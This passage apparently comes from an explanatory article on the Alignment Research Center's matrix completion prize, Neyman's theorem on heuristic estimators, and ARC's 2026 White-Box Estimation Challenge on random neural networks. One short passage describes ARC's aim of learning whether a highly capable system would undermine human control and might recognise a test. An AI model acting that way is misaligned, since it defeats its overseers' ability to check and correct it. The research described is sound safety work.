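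Searching only among PSD matrices would be awkward, so Angell allows any symmetric Y with zeros in the right places and adds a penalty. The function to minimise, f(Y), is the sum of products plus α times the amount by which the smallest eigenvalue of Y falls below zero. The constant α must exceed the trace of any completion (the sum of its diagonal entries, which the input supplies). With α this large, f is never negative if a completion exists, so a negative value at any allowed Y, PSD or not, proves that there is no completion.

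The search uses the spectral bundle method, which Christoph Helmberg and Franz Rendl developed for large SDPs. It starts at Y = 0, where f is 0, and repeats these steps:

1. Build a simple lower estimate of f from eigenvectors found so far.
2. Minimise that estimate plus a charge, set by a parameter ρ, for moving away from the current Y.
3. Compute an extreme eigenvector of the sparse matrix at the new point, which gives the true value of f there.
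4. Move to the new point if f has fallen by a large enough share of the predicted amount. Otherwise stay put and use the new eigenvector to improve the estimate.

The method also builds up a matrix X that is always PSD. For Question 2, this X is the answer, and ε measures how far its entries are from the m known ones. Angell claims that about 1/ε rounds are enough for Question 1 and 1/ε² for Question 2. The Lanczos method supplies the eigenvector in each round, at a cost of nm or m/√ε, whichever is smaller. The claimed totals, ignoring logarithmic factors, are:

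| Problem | Claimed running time |
|---|---|
| Question 1 | the smaller of nm/ε and m/ε^1.5 |
| Question 2, storing X in full | n²/ε² plus the smaller of nm/ε² and m/ε^2.5 |
| Question 2, storing a compressed X | n√m/ε² plus the smaller of nm/ε² and m/ε^2.5 |

The compressed version relies on a theorem that some completion has rank at most about √(2m), so a summary with about √m columns is enough.

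The method works well in practice. Ding and Grimmer (2020), in *Revisiting Spectral Bundle Methods*, used a version of it to solve an SDP with billions of unknowns in minutes. But Angell's proof for Question 1 has a gap, because it begins by choosing a point where f is lowest and uses the value there to set ρ, and f has no minimum when no completion exists. In that case f is negative at some Y, and doubling Y doubles f, so repeated doubling lowers f without limit. The convergence theory that Ding and Grimmer review also assumes that the function reaches a minimum.

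The stopping rule has the same problem. Angell's algorithm is supposed to decide whether the minimum of f is at least −ε, but without a limit on the size of Y, the lowest value is either 0 or minus infinity. A negative value of f still proves that no completion exists, but the paper doesn't establish how long to search before concluding that one does.

The natural fix is to restrict Y to PSD matrices with trace 1. The lowest possible sum then equals the largest minimum eigenvalue that any filling can have. Dividing the four-vector proof by its trace, 4√2, gives the correct value of −0.41. The threshold of −ε would then match ARC's tolerance, but Angell's bound on the number of rounds would need a new proof.

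Question 2 avoids this difficulty because a completion always exists and f has its minimum at Y = 0, but the hidden constants are too large. The proof's bound on the number of rounds is proportional to G²/ε², where G is the steepest slope of f that the method encounters. This slope can be as large as a multiple of α, and α must exceed the trace. If the rows of A have length 1, the trace is n, so the bound is about n²/ε² rounds. Each round takes time at least m, which brings the bound on total time to at least n³ even at modest precision, whereas multiplying A by its transpose takes about n^2.25. The algorithm may be much faster than this bound on many inputs, but the proof doesn't show that it meets ARC's target, even with ε fixed.

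Angell also simplifies the analysis by using the same error for each eigenvector as for the final answer, and acknowledges that this is unlikely to hold in practice. Since f multiplies the eigenvalue by α, the eigenvalue would have to be about n times more accurate than f.

### Where the questions stand

Both questions appear to be open in the form ARC posed. When m is near n, the target running time for each is n². For Question 2, direct multiplication is within a factor of n^0.25 of that target. For Question 1, the gap is a factor of about n^0.75 by Christiano's estimate for SDP solvers, or n^0.25 if researchers are right to expect a method that takes n^ω time.

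Most research on matrix completion has a different aim. Lee and Shraibman describe the usual task as recovering an unknown matrix from some of its entries, often by looking for one of low rank. Christiano also pointed to a large literature on PSD completions, but it is mostly about finding completions with particular properties, and he didn't think its techniques would reduce the running time to nm.

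*Maximal entropy in the moment body* (2025) gives a practical method for testing whether a partial matrix has a PSD completion with trace 1, and compares its running times with those of SDPNAL+, an existing SDP solver. The method benefits from sparsity because each step only has to handle the known entries. But it takes longer as the number of known entries grows, partly because it needs more steps. The timings are for sample matrices, so they can't answer a question about every possible pattern.

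Kelner's solver may be more useful for Question 1. A proof that no completion exists is a matrix with nonzero entries only in the m known positions, so inverse iteration can check a proposed proof, to within a small tolerance, in about the time ARC allowed. An algorithm for Question 1 would still have to find the proof, or show that none exists, just as quickly.

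## What did ARC conclude, and what did it do next?

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) closed the contest in December 2023, it concluded that the two problems were hard and that it probably wasn't overlooking a simple solution. ARC had spent much of that year working out which properties a heuristic estimator needs for its uses in alignment. The contest was part of that work, and ARC gave up one of the properties it had wanted partly because of the contest's outcome.

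### The abandoned property

The second question was based on this property, that the estimate of v^T AA^T v should be a non-negative quadratic function of v. ARC still expected every estimate to equal v^T B v for a single table B, because linearity requires it. But it now thought that guaranteeing B is positive semidefinite would be algorithmically difficult, so it no longer expected a natural estimator to have this property.

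This was a judgement that nobody had proved. Given enough time, an algorithm can always find a suitable B by computing all of AA^T, so the doubt was about whether one could do so within ARC's time limit. Entrants had only from early May to the end of September to compete for a $5,000 prize, so the lack of a solution is only modest evidence that no fast enough algorithm exists. But ARC also had a theorem that made it doubt requirements of this kind.

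### Neyman's theorem

Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, studied estimators for the fraction of inputs on which a Boolean circuit outputs 1. A Boolean circuit takes a string of bits and outputs 0 or 1. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) proved that no polynomial-time estimator can combine linearity, respect for proofs and "0-1 boundedness" unless P = PP. 0-1 boundedness means that the estimates lie between 0 and 1, whatever the circuit and the arguments.

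P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. PP contains those that a fast randomised algorithm can answer correctly with probability above one half, even if only slightly above. A typical PP problem is to decide whether a logical formula is true for more than half of all possible settings of its variables. A fast method for such problems could also be used to count exactly how many settings make a formula true and to solve every problem in NP, so almost all researchers expect P and PP to differ.

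The proof uses formulas made of k clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three variables with "or", and each variable may appear plain or negated. Neyman treats these 3k choices of sign as extra inputs, alongside the values of the n variables. Over all settings of the signs and values, each clause is true with probability 7/8, independently of the others, so the formula is true in exactly (7/8)^k of the settings. The estimator receives a proof of this, plus eight short proofs for each clause. Each short proof takes one of the eight ways to make the clause false and shows that the whole formula is then false, whatever the remaining bits are.

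The rest follows in four steps:

1. Each of the eight proofs covers a group of settings, and respect for proofs makes the group's estimate 0. By linearity, the estimates for the individual settings in the group average to 0. None can be negative, so all of them are 0.
2. Every setting that makes the formula false belongs to one of these groups, so the estimator gives 0 for all the false settings.
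3. The estimates for the true settings are at most 1, but the overall average has to be (7/8)^k, which is exactly the share of settings that are true. Each of them must therefore get an estimate of exactly 1.
4. Fixing the signs picks out one particular formula. By linearity, its estimate is the exact fraction of variable settings that satisfy it, and multiplying by 2^n gives the exact count.

With 20 clauses and 20 variables, 161 short proofs would guarantee that the estimator is correct for all 2^80 settings. A fast estimator with the three properties would therefore be a fast way to count solutions.

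ARC states the theorem slightly differently, requiring the estimator to respect any proof that f(x) ≥ 0 for all x. The same argument applies, because proofs that a circuit's output is always between 0 and 1 can replace the assumption of 0-1 boundedness.

Linearity and respect for proofs are compatible if estimates can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Neyman gives a polynomial-time algorithm with both properties. It collects the linear constraints that the supplied proofs establish, finds numbers that satisfy them all, and extends those numbers to other circuits while preserving linearity. For the formulas above, it reproduces an estimate that Neyman had derived by linear regression, given suitable facts about each variable. In a test on 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, that estimate explained 78% of the variation in the true fractions. But it can be negative,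 because regression minimises squared error, and by that measure an estimate of −0.2 is no worse than 0.4 if the true fraction is 0.1.

The theorem separates polynomial time from what is probably exponential time. ARC's matrix problems have polynomial-time algorithms that are just slower than ARC wanted, so the theorem doesn't show that those problems are hard. But in both cases, a single short proof covers infinitely or exponentially many quantities that are related by linearity. Making the estimator respect the proof for all of them at once can take far more computation than checking the proof.

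### A proof for each direction

ARC therefore expected to settle for a weaker requirement. Let π(v) be a proof that v^T AA^T v ≥ 0 for one particular v. Under the weaker requirement, the estimate has to be non-negative only when the estimator has received both π and π(v). Neyman's definition of respect for proofs already works this way, since it covers individual proofs but not universal ones.

Such proofs are easy to supply because the quantity is a squared length. The estimator saves work because it only has to correct B for the directions someone has asked about.

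In the three-vector example, where x is the unknown a·c, the estimate for v = (1, −2, 1) is −1.2 + 2x, or −1.2 with a zero in the blank. Under the new requirement this is acceptable until someone supplies the proof for that v, after which x has to be at least 0.6. ARC didn't specify how an estimator should make the correction. If it changes x as little as possible, the estimates go like this:

| Proofs supplied | x | Estimate for (1, −2, 1) | Estimate for (1, −1.8, 1) | Estimate for (1, 2, 1) |
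|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1.2 | −1.24 | 13.2 |
| For (1, −2, 1) | 0.6 | 0 | −0.04 | 14.4 |
| For (1, −2, 1) and (1, −1.8, 1) | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0 | 14.44 |

After the first proof, the table still isn't PSD, because it gives a negative estimate in the direction (1, −1.8, 1). A second proof raises x to 0.62, the lowest valid value. With several blanks, the set of valid fillings usually has curved edges, so no finite list of directions defines it exactly. ARC said that, in general, all one can say about B is that nobody yet knows a direction in which it gives a negative estimate.

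The first correction gives 0, the same answer as replacing negative estimates with zero. Christiano and colleagues rejected that repair in 2022, objecting that it breaks linearity, but the first correction avoids this problem. Let p be a + c and q be 2b. The squared lengths of p + q and p − q must add up to twice the sum of the squared lengths of p and q. With x = 0, both totals are 12. Changing only the estimate for p − q, from −1.2 to 0, raises the first total to 13.2 but leaves the second at 12. Raising x to 0.6 also changes the estimate for p, and both totals become 14.4.

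The other complaint was that zero is a poor guess, and the new, weaker requirement doesn't fix that. Setting x to 0.81, the maximum-entropy value, would give a more sensible estimate of 0.42. The requirement allows this answer, but it also allows 0, including for the chains where the uncorrected estimates were −2.2 and −78.2. ARC didn't return to this complaint when it announced the results.

A table that changes with each v also has drawbacks. If someone estimates p + q before supplying the proof for p − q, and estimates p − q afterwards, the answers are 13.2 and 0, but they come from different tables. To get consistent answers, a user has to collect all the relevant proofs before computing any estimates, and use the same set for every estimate. Until the table happens to be PSD, no random variables have the covariances it contains, so nobody can use it to simulate the system.

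A proof about one direction also shifts the estimates for others. This is reasonable in the example, but Neyman shows how it can go wrong. If nothing is known about three circuits, an estimator that averages all the possibilities gives 1/2 for each. Suppose the estimator is then given a fourth circuit that outputs 1 exactly when the other three all do, together with the inequalities that always hold between the four. Its estimate for the first circuit rises to 14/25, although the new facts would have been true whatever the first three circuits were. Neyman found it difficult to define "irrelevant" precisely enough to rule out such changes.

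### From unpredictable errors to beating sampling

While refining these requirements, ARC also looked for new ones. The October 2024 paper on iterated expectations, which mostly describes work from 2023, starts from the idea that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If an estimator is given a proof that a quantity is at least 0 but still outputs −1.2, it violates this principle, because the proof shows that the estimate is at least 1.2 too low.

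Christiano and colleagues first tried to formalise the principle as "iterated estimation". If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) should equal G(Y | Π′). In the example with the digits of square roots, the estimate with no arguments is 90. The estimator's prediction of its estimate after a proof about √101 should also be 90, even though that proof will raise the estimate to 90.5.

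An estimator could satisfy this definition by treating expressions that contain G as a special case, without reasoning any better about anything else. The definition also requires analysing the estimator's output on a description of itself, which is awkward for any complicated algorithm. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a property called accuracy, which requires errors to average zero over a known distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors.

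One test case was the average product of several Gaussian variables with known covariances. Computing an accurate linear estimator for it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. ARC conjectured that the same is true of accurate estimators in general. After meeting obstacles in a second case too, it rejected accuracy as the right formalisation and left the question open.

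ARC's later work has a more concrete test, which is whether a method beats sampling with the same amount of compute. One ARC researcher wrote that in 2025 the center made conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since the researcher interned there in 2022. ARC has also developed fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems involving averages of random products.

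Its main test case is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network whose nonlinear step, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, and the task is to estimate the average of each output over Gaussian random inputs.

The first layer needs no sampling. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, which is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation s equal to the length of the neuron's row of weights. After ReLU, its average is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. For a neuron in the second layer with weights v, the variance before ReLU is v^T C v, the same kind of expression as in the prize problems, where C holds the covariances of the first layer's outputs. But those outputs aren't Gaussian, so means and covariances don't fully describe them, and the errors from using only these can build up from layer to layer. Cumulant propagation reduces the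 errors by also tracking higher-order features of the distribution, such as its skew.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed methods of this kind that outperform sampling on wide networks. The methods break down as networks get deeper, and in May 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve on them. ARC's long-term aim, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, is to answer questions such as whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in unusual situations. Running such a system on many inputs may not answer this, because it might recognise a test. ARC is betting that it can first learn to analyse random networks and then adapt that analysis to each step of training.

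The contest's first full phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The computing budget allowed about 65,000 runs of a network on different inputs, enough to estimate each output's average to within roughly 0.4% of its standard deviation. ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, reported in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. AIcrowd announced that the second phase would use networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. A win for such methods in the second phase would therefore be weaker evidence about deep, narrow networks.

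The second phase closed on 17 October, and a participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. Neither organisation appears to have published final results by early December.

### Three kinds of contest

ARC's first large contest, in early 2022, was much less precise than the matrix prize. It was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle the counterexamples ARC had in mind. ARC thought many people could contribute because it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies. It also saw the contest as a good way for people to understand how it approaches research.

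| | ELK prize, 2022 | Matrix completion prize, 2023 | White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Propose a training strategy | Find a fast algorithm or prove hardness | Estimate the average outputs of random networks |
| Test | ARC looks for counterexamples | ARC checks a proof | A program measures the error, and ARC judges the ideas |
| Money | $274,000 awarded | $1,500 awarded | $150,000 on offer |

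ARC received 197 ELK proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. It could reward a promising idea even if the idea failed in some cases. The matrix questions had much clearer criteria for success, but no scale for measuring partial progress. The 2026 contest has one, because an entry that lowers the error slightly gets a slightly better score. Jacob Hilton, one of the winners named in ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, is now on the 2026 contest's organising committee.

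ARC says it chose the 2026 design because it now thinks it can make progress on some of its core problems by steadily improving a well-defined score, and because it wants to be ready to use language models as they get better at such work. It encourages contestants to use these models, but admits that it may not learn much of general use from entries that models mostly wrote. ARC says its previous prizes have "either been more pedagogical or less central to our agenda", but it doesn't mention the matrix contest by name or present the new design as a response to it.

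Judging entries by score has drawbacks. ARC warned that contestants could cheat the program that counts their computation, and the second phase's rules banned any calculation outside it. An entry can also score well without an explanation. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey by one participant, cites a write-up whose author checked 1,405 scored entries and found that 864 did better than the author's own. Nearly all of those 864 were undocumented.

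ARC offered separate prizes for algorithmic ideas, worth $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), these are meant for the entry whose new mechanistic ideas improve most on known methods. Heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and indecipherable code count for less, and entrants must disclose how much they relied on language models. Prize winners must release their code under an open-source licence, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*.
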